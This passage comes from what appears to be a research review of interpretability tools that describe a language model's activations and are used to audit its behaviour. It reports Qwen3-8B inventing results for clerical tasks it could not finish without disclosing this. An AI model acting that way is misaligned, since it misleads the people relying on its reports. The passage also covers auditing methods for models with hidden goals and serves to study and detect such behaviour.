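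One way to test whether a description captures what the model uses is to check whether it helps predict the model's behaviour in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct option, then one with the square next to a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge read a description of its activation at the square and estimated whether the square had caused the error. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the method helped. They cite experiments by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues in which NLAs and several similar tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

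Another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests is more encouraging. They gave Qwen clerical tasks that it could not complete and kept the cases where it invented a result without disclosing this. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which indicated that the result was fake. Only about 1% of descriptions did so when Qwen had invented nothing. The scores varied too much between training runs to compare one NLA with another, but some descriptions did contain a true claim that Qwen's answer had left out.

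Šekrst and Geld also propose a way to check a single clause, based on the editing method. An auditor changes the clause and runs the reconstructor again. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score didn't support the clause. If it changes, the auditor adds the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and checks whether the behaviour changes as the clause predicts. This requires no access to the model's hidden beliefs, so auditors could use it on a model whose goals they don't know.

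As with the "mouse" edit, though, the added vector may just promote whatever the new wording mentions, so that wording should not mention the behaviour being predicted.
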